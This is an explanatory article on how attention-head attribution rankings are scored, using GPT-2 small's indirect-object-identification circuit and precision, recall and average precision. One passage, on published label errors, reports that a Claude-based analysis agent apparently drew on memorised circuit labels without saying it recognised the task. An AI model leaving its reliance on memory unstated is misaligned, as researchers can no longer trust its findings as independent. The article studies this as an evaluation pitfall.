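# Evaluating attention-head attribution methods with precision, recall and intervention effects

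## Attention heads, circuits and what a head ranking claims

Head attribution methods score every attention head in a transformer language model for its part in some behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and rank the heads by score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs, use these rankings to choose which few of a model's hundreds or thousands of heads to study closely.

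Researchers usually check a head ranking in one of two ways. Some compare the top heads with a set that other researchers labelled by hand. Others intervene on the top heads and measure how much the model's output changes. They either ablate the heads, replacing their output with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, or steer them, changing what they attend to or write. The two checks do not always agree, and a good result on either can fit several explanations of what the heads do.

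### What a head reads and writes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers for each token position. Every layer adds to these vectors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total, or residual stream, as the channel through which the model's components exchange information. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Heads are usually labeled layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

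Inside a head, one set of weights determines where it reads. The head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that position and each earlier one, and a softmax turns the matches into attention weights that sum to one. Another set of weights determines what the head writes. At the last position of a prompt, head *h* adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$o_h = \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, W_O^{h} v_{h,j}$$

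Here α is the attention weight on position *j*, *v* is the head's value vector at that position, and *W* is the matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. Two heads with identical attention weights can write quite different vectors.

The final state of the stream is the sum of the input embedding and everything the heads and MLPs wrote:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_h o_h + \sum_\ell m_\ell$$

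After a normalisation step, the model takes the dot product of this total with a vector *u* for each possible next token. The result is the token's logit, a raw score that a softmax converts into a probability.

The total is a sum, so each head contributes a share of it, but these shares are not independent. Head 9.9 computes its attention weights from a stream that nine earlier layers have already written to, so its contribution changes if theirs do.

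Researchers describe such dependencies with circuits. A model can be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) define it as the smallest subgraph that is faithful, meaning that corrupting every edge outside it leaves the model's performance on the task roughly unchanged. They count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A ranking of heads is a list of nodes without the edges between them.

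### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of the work on head attribution uses one circuit as its test case. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". Choosing the name that appears only once solves the task.

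The standard measure of success is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name still had an average probability of only 49%, because many other words can follow "to". The logit difference does not include those words.

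Researchers commonly prefer the logit difference to a single logit or probability for two reasons. Subtraction cancels the effect of components that raise both names alike, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out. The difference can also reveal components that work against the right answer, which is partly why *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends it. However, a head that only makes names in general more likely to come next raises both logits equally and scores zero, although the model could hardly do the task without that contribution.

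Wang and colleagues traced influence backwards from the logits, examined attention patterns, and assigned 26 heads to seven roles:

- Duplicate token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Induction heads, at the second "John", attend to that following token and so produce the same duplication signal by another route.
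- S-inhibition heads, at the end of the prompt, attend to the second "John" and turn the name mover heads' attention away from that name (S stands for subject).
- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy the name to the output.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in the same way but write against them, which lowers the logit difference.
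- Backup name mover heads do not normally move the right name to the output, but take over when researchers knock out the regular name movers.

### How the methods score a head

The cheapest score is attention mass, the average attention that a head places on a token that matters for the task. For IOI one might take attention from the last position to "Mary":

$$\text{mass}(h) = \text{mean over prompts of } \alpha_{h,\text{Mary}}$$

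The three name movers score well on it, averaging 0.59. Some researchers assign a head's entire role from such averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, labels heads by their mean attention to the previous token, the first token and the earlier occurrence of the current token.

The formula uses only the attention weights α, so it does not measure what the head does with the attended token. Negative name movers also attend to names, so attention mass cannot distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" from one that suppresses it. S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so they score low on attention to "Mary".

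Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the gap between a head's attention and its contribution to the answer with two heads that read from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 but writes almost nothing in the direction of the answer. The other has a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to the answer's logit, so ranking by attention puts the wrong head first. Their experimental results were more mixed. When they added the vector each head writes to an otherwise identical attention-only score, ablating the selected heads had a larger effect in three of six models and about the same effect in two. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score did better once they removed 20 or more heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*,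 review older evidence that attention can be a poor guide to importance. Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that removing some heads with high average attention had a negligible effect, while some inconspicuous heads proved critical.

Direct logit attribution scores the written vector instead. It takes the dot product of a head's output with the difference between the two name vectors:

$$\text{DLA}(h) = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot o_h$$

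Ignoring normalisation, this score is how many logits the head itself adds to the gap between the names. Name movers have positive scores and negative name movers have negative ones, so *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) ranks candidates by absolute value to keep heads that suppress the answer. One can also split the score by source position, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does, to see how much of a head's contribution came from each token of the prompt.

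Direct logit attribution leaves out a head's effects on the output through other components. For example, an S-inhibition head writes a vector that changes the queries of the name movers one to three layers later. That vector's dot product with the name vectors could be close to zero even when the logit difference depends heavily on the head. The score therefore tends to favour late layers, where little computation remains between a head and the output. Gema and colleagues used a variant of direct logit attribution that contrasts the relevant passage with the rest of the text, and compared its top ten heads with the top ten from activation patching. The lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

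Activation patching replaces a head's output and measures the consequences. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, for instance the same sentence with three unrelated names, and saves every head's output from both. A further run on the clean prompt then substitutes the corrupted value for one head and lets all later layers recompute. The head's score is the fall in the logit difference (LD):

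$$\Delta_h = \text{LD}(\text{clean}) - \text{LD}(\text{clean, with } o_h \text{ replaced by } o'_h)$$

This takes 144 extra runs per pair of prompts for GPT-2 small, but the score includes indirect as well as direct influence, so S-inhibition heads can rank highly.

The ranking depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching only finds components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If the clean prompt has the names in the order John, Mary, John and the corrupted one has Mary, John, Mary, the indirect object changes from Mary to John but stays in second place. A head that only tracks position has the same output on both prompts, so patching it has no effect. Wang and colleagues found that S-inhibition heads influence the name movers more through the subject's position than through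 its name, so this corruption would probably underrate the S-inhibition heads.

The direction of the patch also affects a head's rank. Putting corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why the two tests can give different results with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Noising the head breaks the prediction, but denoising it does not restore the prediction because "Peace" is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron does restore it. A ranking by noising would therefore put the head near the top, and a ranking by denoising would put it near the bottom.

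Attribution methods rank head 9.6 very differently. Wang and colleagues identified it as a name mover using path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced output acts only along chosen connections, here those that lead to the logits without passing through another head. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several rankings of the IOI heads and reports that some methods score 9.6 highly while others, including causal interventions, place it among the lowest. This may be because backup heads compensate for its loss when all the later layers are free to respond, but the comparison does not establish that. A head's direct effect and its total effect are different quantities, and either can be used as its causal score.

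Attribution patching is a cheap estimate of the activation patching score. Instead of a separate run for each head, it multiplies the change in the head's output by the gradient of the logit difference at the clean prompt:

$$\hat{\Delta}_h = (o_h - o'_h) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial o_h}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass yield this number for every head at once. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly between the original activation and its replacement. Attention weights often violate this assumption. When a softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in a query or key barely changes the weights, but a large one might shift them to a different token. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives. Hanna and colleagues reduce the problem with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the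 corrupted and clean inputs, so that a zero gradient at one point does not make the whole score zero.

The approximation's accuracy depends on the model and on the unit scored. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak fit with activation patching for individual edges (R² = 0.27). Agreement can be far better for whole heads. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.983 in Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. The remaining errors can be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traces 80% of the error in a GPT-2 test to four components. On IOI, according to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), head 4.11 ranks 7th by its true patching effect but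 27th by the gradient estimate, so a top-20 list based on the estimate would omit it even if the two rankings correlate well overall.

Researchers use probes and learned codes to test what information a head's output contains. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from that output, such as which name is the indirect object, and its accuracy on new prompts becomes the head's score. A learned code represents the output as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. The usual tool, a sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary *D* and encodes each output as a mostly zero vector *z*, so that *Dz* is close to the output. Researchers can then score a head by how well its active entries track the behaviour.

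Barez and colleagues class probes as correlational unless an intervention backs them up, and an experiment by Pinier and colleagues shows why. When they removed 130 heads from Llama-3.1-70B, the model's accuracy on the pattern task fell by 5.5 percentage points, but a classifier that read the outputs of later heads still identified the pattern every time. High probe accuracy shows that a property is present in a head's output, but not that later layers use it.

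### Three claims and three metrics

Calling a list of heads "the IOI heads" may mean that their activity correlates with the behaviour, that the behaviour depends on them, or that each performs a named role. Attention mass and probe accuracy support only the claim of correlation. Activation patching tests for dependence, though only for the prompts used, and attribution patching estimates it. Direct logit attribution falls between correlation and dependence, because it measures almost exactly what a head added to the logits in one run but not what would have happened without the head.

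Ranking heads by correlation can give very different results from ranking them by how much the model depends on them. Pinier and colleagues ranked the heads of 17 models by how closely their outputs resembled human brain signals recorded during the same pattern task. The rank correlation between this resemblance and the patching score averaged 0.017. Removing the heads with the highest patching scores lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads did, while for the most brain-like heads this difference was at most 12.8 points.

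A claim about a head's role needs its own evidence. Patching 9.9 lowered the logit difference, but Wang and colleagues had further evidence for calling it a name mover. They checked that the three name movers attend to the right name, and that stronger attention to a name goes with more output in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). They also passed the internal vectors for many names through each name mover's output weights, and the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A role established on one task need not hold on another. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated sequences, but in the IOI circuit their output marks the position of the first "John".

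Overlap with labels can be measured as precision, the share of top-ranked heads that belong to a reference set, or as recall, the share of the reference set that appears among the top-ranked heads. It is only indirect evidence for the role claim, because a high score means that the method found heads other researchers had already assigned roles, and the score can be no more reliable than those labels. An accurate ranking can also score low. For example, the IOI set includes backup name movers, which by definition do little name moving in an ordinary run. The methods compared in *Matryoshka attribution* consistently rank one of them, head 11.2, very low, which may be correct if the ranking is meant to describe the unmodified model.

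Ablation effect, the loss of performance from removing the top heads, measures how much the model depends on those heads. It does not identify their roles, since removing either duplicate token heads or name movers can lower the logit difference.

Steering effect measures how far the output moves in a chosen direction when one changes what the heads attend to or write. It also concerns dependence, but it measures what the heads can do to the output under an altered input or pattern, which may differ from what they ordinarily do. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports an experiment that ran IOI prompts through EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and forced one head at a time to place 99% of its attention on a chosen token. The most effective change raised the logit difference by more than 57% from its normal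 value of 5.26. Changing heads that already attended strongly to the chosen token generally produced no increase. A head may therefore contribute in every normal run and still show almost no steering effect, because its attention to the token can increase only slightly.

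## Choosing the reference set of hand-labelled heads

Measuring precision and recall requires a list of heads that count as correct. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues compiled that list. They made several judgement calls in doing so, and anyone who uses the list has to make a few more. Each of these choices can change a method's score.

### From path patching to 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they picked a receiver, such as the logits or the queries of heads they had already found, and looked for earlier heads that influence the logit difference through it. To test a head, they ran the model on an IOI prompt and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeated the IOI run with the tested head's output taken from the other sentence and all other heads frozen at their original outputs, and saved the resulting input to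 the receiver. In a final run they gave the receiver this saved input, recomputed everything after it, and measured the change in the logit difference.

MLPs recomputed their outputs, so an effect that passed through an MLP still counted as direct. Each result was averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs.

With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them (the name movers) sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching two others (the negative name movers) raised it. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influenced them. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four were named S-inhibition heads.

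Wang and colleagues found four more heads by searching through the values of the S-inhibition heads, and split them by attention pattern into two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. Searching through the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct patterns. The researchers called these three "fuzzy" but gave them the same role names, even though one of them, 5.8, put less than 0.1 of its attention on the token that an induction head should attend to. They then found two previous token heads through the keys of the induction heads, for a total of 18.

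The other eight came from a check for missing name movers. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the answer. They kept the eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they called arbitrary.

| Role | Number | Heads | Where path patching found them |
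|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits, with the opposite sign |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | S-inhibition values (keys for 0.10) |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | S-inhibition values (keys for 5.8 and 5.9) |
| Previous token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Induction heads' keys |
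| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, after knocking out the name movers |

The evidence for these roles is uneven. The name movers passed the copying tests described earlier. Several early heads also matched their labels outside the task, on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of a token. The fuzzy head 0.10 did not stand out on this test. Wang and colleagues note that they ran out of time for some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads.

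The backup heads are the most mixed group. Four resemble name movers. Two, 10.2 and 11.9, attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 11.2 favours the first "John", which is the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively.

The list also appears to be incomplete. If the 26 heads were everything the model uses for IOI, removing some of them should have a similar effect on the isolated circuit and on the full model. This held for random subsets and for whole roles. However, a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the model's normal value. In those cases, components outside the list had a large effect on the full model's output.

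### Labels that come from interventions

A head is in the IOI set because an experiment showed that replacing its output with a value from a three-name sentence changed the logit difference. Activation patching with the same corrupted sentences and metric closely resembles that experiment, so if it agrees with the labels, that is partly because both use the same kind of evidence.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching researchers had been doing by hand. ACDC starts at the output and replaces the value of each incoming edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a threshold, then moves to earlier components. For IOI, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used the same kind of three-name sentences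 as Wang and colleagues. One run took eight minutes on a single GPU and kept nine heads, all of them among the 26.

This is good evidence that ACDC can reproduce part of a laborious manual search, but weaker evidence that the nine heads are the mechanism. The manual search and the algorithm would both miss the same kinds of heads, such as those whose output is much the same whether the prompt has two names or three.

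Attention-based rankings are less closely tied to the labels but not fully independent of them, because Wang and colleagues used attention patterns to distinguish duplicate token heads from induction heads. Close agreement between an attention-only ranking and the IOI set would be more informative than the same agreement from a patching method. Avoiding this dependence altogether requires a model whose circuit researchers built in themselves.

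### Choices that change the set

*Backup heads.* *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the IOI circuit as 18 heads in six roles, without the backups. This list suits a ranking meant to describe the unmodified model. The 26-head version, which includes the backups, makes more sense if the question is which heads can move the right name to the output, including after the model is damaged. A method that ranked the 18 non-backup heads highest would have a recall at 18 of 100% against the shorter list and 69% against the longer one.

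The circuit's performance does not determine which list is better. Wang and colleagues found that the exact choice of backup heads made little difference to performance. They also tested a 13-head circuit without the backup heads, negative name movers or fuzzy heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. They still preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one failed when they removed further heads, whereas the full model performed much better after the same removals.

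The negative name movers help determine GPT-2 small's logits, but they make the model worse at the task. Including them is reasonable if the reference set is supposed to cover every head that affects the answer, in which case the ranking should use absolute scores. Some methods cannot find such heads. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC optimise the logit difference, it never recovered the negative name movers. It recovered them with a metric that compares the full output distributions, but only at a very low threshold, where it also kept heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These extra heads count as errors against the published list, but since there are signs that the list is incomplete, they could also be heads that the list should have included.

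Even the sign of a head's effect can depend on which other heads are active. After Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name mover heads, the direct effect of head 10.7 became positive.

Strictly speaking, the IOI circuit consists of heads at particular token positions. The duplicate token heads matter at the second "John", and the name movers matter at the end of the prompt. A head chosen at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small has an 18% chance of being one of the 26 in the reference set, but a randomly chosen head-position pair has only a 1.1% chance of being in it.

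Most head rankings ignore position, which makes them simpler to score but loses information. A head can rank highly because of what it does at a position unrelated to its label. A head can also have different functions at different positions, as researchers found for head 1.4 when they hand-labelled the heads of a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings. Conmy and colleagues point out that ACDC could not have separated these functions, because it treated each head as a single unit across all positions.

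Wang and colleagues did not include MLPs in their circuit, although the model needs them for the task. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any one of the later MLPs had little effect, but knocking out all of the later ones together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The omission matters little when a method ranks only heads. If it ranks heads and MLPs together, the evaluator has to decide whether to count a highly ranked MLP as correct, count it as an error, or ignore it.

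Conmy and colleagues had to make this decision because ACDC works on edges. They added every MLP to the reference circuit and split each head into its queries, keys and values. Wherever the published diagram links two roles, they connected every head in one role to every head in the other. The result has 1,041 edges. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) counts 110 edges for the same published circuit. Edge-level scores against "the IOI circuit" are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same version.

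### Labels and the prompts behind them

The IOI labels come from a narrow set of sentences. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, 100 English first names and short lists of places and objects. In every prompt, discarding the repeated name gives the answer.

Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts where that rule stops working. Their DoubleIO prompts insert a short sentence such as "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", so both names appear twice. TripleIO adds another sentence about Mary. The model gets worse at the task but does not fail. Its logit difference falls from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 on DoubleIO and 1.23 on TripleIO. A difference of 2.12 still means odds of about 89 to 11 in favour of the right name.

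The isolated 26-head circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain:

| Prompts | Original circuit's logit difference | Full model's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.12 | 3.48 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.72 | 2.12 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 3.17 | 1.23 | 259% |

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to ablate every path outside it. In the original IOI circuit, the second "John" is the only token with a path into the duplicate token heads. The circuit can therefore detect only the repetition of "John", the name it needs to suppress, so the ablation itself nearly determines the answer. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it puts more than twice as much on "John".

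The team then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the full model solves them. They report that the DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits use the same 26 heads, but DoubleIO has ten more edges, which carry information from the second "Mary", and TripleIO has another ten for the third. These extra edges work against the right answer because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well.

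A reference set of heads can be reused unchanged for DoubleIO, but a set of head-position pairs needs new entries for the second "Mary". The head list may still be incomplete, because the new circuits were built by extending the old one, and the DoubleIO circuit reached only about 77% of the model's logit difference. Both variants also keep the original sentence frame, so the experiment does not show whether the same heads identify indirect objects in freer text.

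### Errors in published labels

Haklay and colleagues came across questionable labels while testing whether a language model could do this kind of analysis. They collected six published circuit analyses, including IOI in two models, and gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads and MLPs in each circuit. The agent had to work out what each component does, using attention patterns, activation patching and projections of the component's output onto the vocabulary. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well overall, but some of its disagreements with the published descriptions led the team to doubt the labels.

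Tigges and colleagues labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head in their 2024 study of IOI. The agent's experiments did not show this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for IOI prompts, since a head could reliably attend to the previous token there but not in ordinary text. However, the check does show that the name "previous token head" is too general for 2.6. The name fits the two previous token heads in GPT-2 small better, since they kept their pattern even on random tokens.

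In the other, larger case, Prakash and colleagues studied how LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects, using prompts that list the contents of several boxes and end with an incomplete sentence such as "Box F contains the". They labelled 40 heads as value fetchers, which find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples, and one, head 14.13, did so in 2%. For five heads, the output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the examples.

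A patching test gave the labels more support. If a head made the correct object less likely, replacing its value with one from another prompt should make that object more likely. For each of the 40 heads, the patch produced an increase of at least 1% in no more than 18% of examples. Many of these heads may therefore belong in the circuit even though "value fetcher" is a poor description of what they do. An inaccurate label matters little if the reference set is only used to check membership, but a high score against the set would be weak evidence that a method had found heads with that role.

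According to Conmy and colleagues, the original researchers' set of eight heads for the Python documentation task included two, 0.2 and 0.4, that turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts, and left out 1.0, which the researchers later added to improve the circuit's performance. Scoring a method against the original list would have counted correct classifications of these three heads as errors. One of the circuits that ACDC found also came closer to the model's logit difference on the task than the eight heads with all connections between them, despite having fewer edges (258 against 464). The logit difference was 0.48 for the model, 0.58 for the ACDC circuit and −0.62 for the hand-labelled circuit.

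Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits in their own evaluation probably include edges that do not belong and miss more important ones, and that this limits what can be concluded from their scores.

Relabelling the heads with a language model is unreliable, at least for well-known circuits, because the model may have memorised the published labels. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit from memory, it gave the correct numbers for all the name movers and S-inhibition heads, though it also wrongly listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, could also describe parts of the circuit from memory. The problem would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terminology.

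To test how much the agent's success depended on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled copies. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. With less shuffling, accuracy hardly fell, either because the agent could still detect the real pattern or because it filled the gaps from memory. The experiment does not show which. For the box task, Claude did not recall the published circuit, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from a single example prompt. Agreement between such an agent and the published labels is therefore not equivalent to a second researcher reaching the same conclusion independently.

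### What imperfect labels can still decide

Despite these errors, the labels are far from arbitrary. Haklay and colleagues also tested the published groupings without relying on anyone's descriptions. For pairs of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where each head reads and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes, then measured how much the model's predictions changed. Swapping two heads with the same function should change little. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published IOI roles in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, while random groupings of the same heads averaged −0.28. The published roles also beat random ones in the other four circuits tested, although they scored only 0.02 in one of them. The test evaluates only how heads are grouped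 within a circuit, so it cannot detect heads that the researchers missed.

The labels are arguably good enough to tell a very good method from a very bad one when the gap between the methods is large compared with the number of doubtful labels. Adding or removing one head from the reference set changes the difference between two methods' counts of correct heads by at most one. If one top-20 list contains at least nine more IOI heads than another, no decision about the eight backup heads can reverse their order. A lead of two or three heads could easily disappear, depending on which backup heads are included.

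The argument also assumes that errors in the labels do not favour one of the methods. This is plausible for two patching methods that use the same corrupted prompts, because any heads missing from the labels are likely to affect both methods' scores similarly. It is less plausible when one method patches and the other only reads attention weights. Some of the patching method's lead may then come from missing the same heads that the labels miss, even if the lead is large.

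## Computing precision and recall at a cutoff

Once the reference set is fixed, scoring a ranking is mostly counting. Suppose a method ranks all 144 heads in GPT-2 small by the absolute size of their scores on IOI. Its top 20 contain 12 of the circuit's 18 non-backup heads, three of its eight backup name movers, and five heads with no IOI label. The ranking is invented, but the labels are published, so the same arithmetic applies to any real method scored on this circuit.

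### Precision, recall and F1

Let *c* be the number of labelled heads among the top *k*, and *m* the size of the reference set. Then

$$P@k = \frac{c}{k}, \qquad R@k = \frac{c}{m}$$

Precision falls when a method selects unlabelled heads, and recall falls when it leaves labelled heads out. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean, which simplifies to a ratio of counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{k+m}$$

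| Reference set | Labelled heads in the top 20 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, with backups | 15 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 18 heads, without backups | 12 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The ranking is the same in both rows. Dropping the backups from the reference set turns three correct selections into errors, so precision falls. It also removes five heads that the method had missed, so recall rises. The two changes nearly cancel in F1, so reporting only F1 hides how much the result depends on the choice of reference set.

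The cutoff of 20 heads limits both metrics. Recall against the longer list, which has 26 heads, cannot exceed 20/26, or 0.77, even for a perfect ranking. Precision against the shorter list cannot exceed 18/20, or 0.90, because that list has only 18 heads.

At a fixed cutoff, recall is precision multiplied by *k/m*, so the two metrics rank methods in the same order, and agreement between them is not additional evidence. They give different information only when *k* or the reference set changes.

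If *k* equals *m*, precision and recall are equal, because both divide the same count by the same number. Every unlabelled head in the selection then takes the place of exactly one labelled head. This makes *k* = *m* a convenient cutoff, since a perfect ranking scores 1.00 on both metrics. Here is the invented ranking at several cutoffs, scored against the 26 labels:

| *k* | Labelled heads found | Precision | Recall | Highest possible recall | F1 |
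|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 26 | 17 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 19 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 144 | 26 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Quite different rankings can have the same precision and recall at a small *k*. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked the 144 heads with a method that uses gradients on paraphrased prompts and needs no corrupted prompts. The method's top ten heads were all among the 26 labelled heads, as were the top ten from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Both methods therefore had a precision of 1 at *k* = 10 and a recall of 0.38, the highest possible at that cutoff. Their precision and recall differed only at larger cutoffs, mostly between ranks 15 and 50, where attribution patching ranked induction and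 duplicate token heads higher than the paraphrase method did.

### Scores that use the whole ranking

Average precision avoids the need to pick one cutoff. It takes the precision at the rank of each labelled head and averages these values over the reference set. If the *i*-th labelled head appears at rank *r*, then

$$AP = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{i}{r_i}$$

Suppose the five unlabelled heads in the invented top 20 are at ranks 4, 9, 13, 16 and 18, and the 11 labelled heads outside it are at ranks 23, 26, 30, 35, 41, 50, 60, 75, 90, 110 and 130. The average precision is then 0.67. Most of that, 0.49, comes from the 15 labelled heads in the top 20, and the other 11 contribute 0.18. Zhang and colleagues' two kinds of method tied at *k* = 10 but differ clearly in average precision. Their paraphrase method scored 0.69, while the attribution patching variants scored 0.86 to 0.89.

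The other common summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of unlabelled heads selected, as the cutoff moves down the ranking. At *k* = 20 the invented method has selected five of the 118 unlabelled heads, so its false positive rate is 0.04. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen labelled head ranks above a randomly chosen unlabelled one. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 such pairs, and the invented ranking has 469 of them in the wrong order, so its AUC is 0.85.

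When labelled heads are rare, AUC can be high even if a ranking puts many unlabelled heads first. For example, suppose a model has 1,024 heads, 26 of them labelled, and a ranking puts 50 unlabelled heads first, followed by all the labelled heads. Each labelled head still outranks 948 of the 998 unlabelled ones, so the AUC is 0.95. The average precision is only 0.20, and none of the top 26 heads is labelled. Average precision is usually more relevant than AUC for choosing a few heads to examine.

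Some methods return an unranked set of components at each setting. To draw a curve for ACDC, Conmy and colleagues varied its threshold and treated each resulting circuit as one point. They joined the best points pessimistically, so that the method got no credit for the gaps between them. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach with 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16. This kind of AUC describes what a method can do over a range of settings, but someone studying a new task without labels would have to pick one setting without knowing which was best.

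### Choosing *k* before seeing the labels

An evaluator who tries many cutoffs and reports the best one will overstate the method's performance. The invented ranking has a precision of 1.00 at *k* = 3 and a recall of 1.00 at *k* = 130. Even a random ranking has an 18% chance of perfect precision at *k* = 1.

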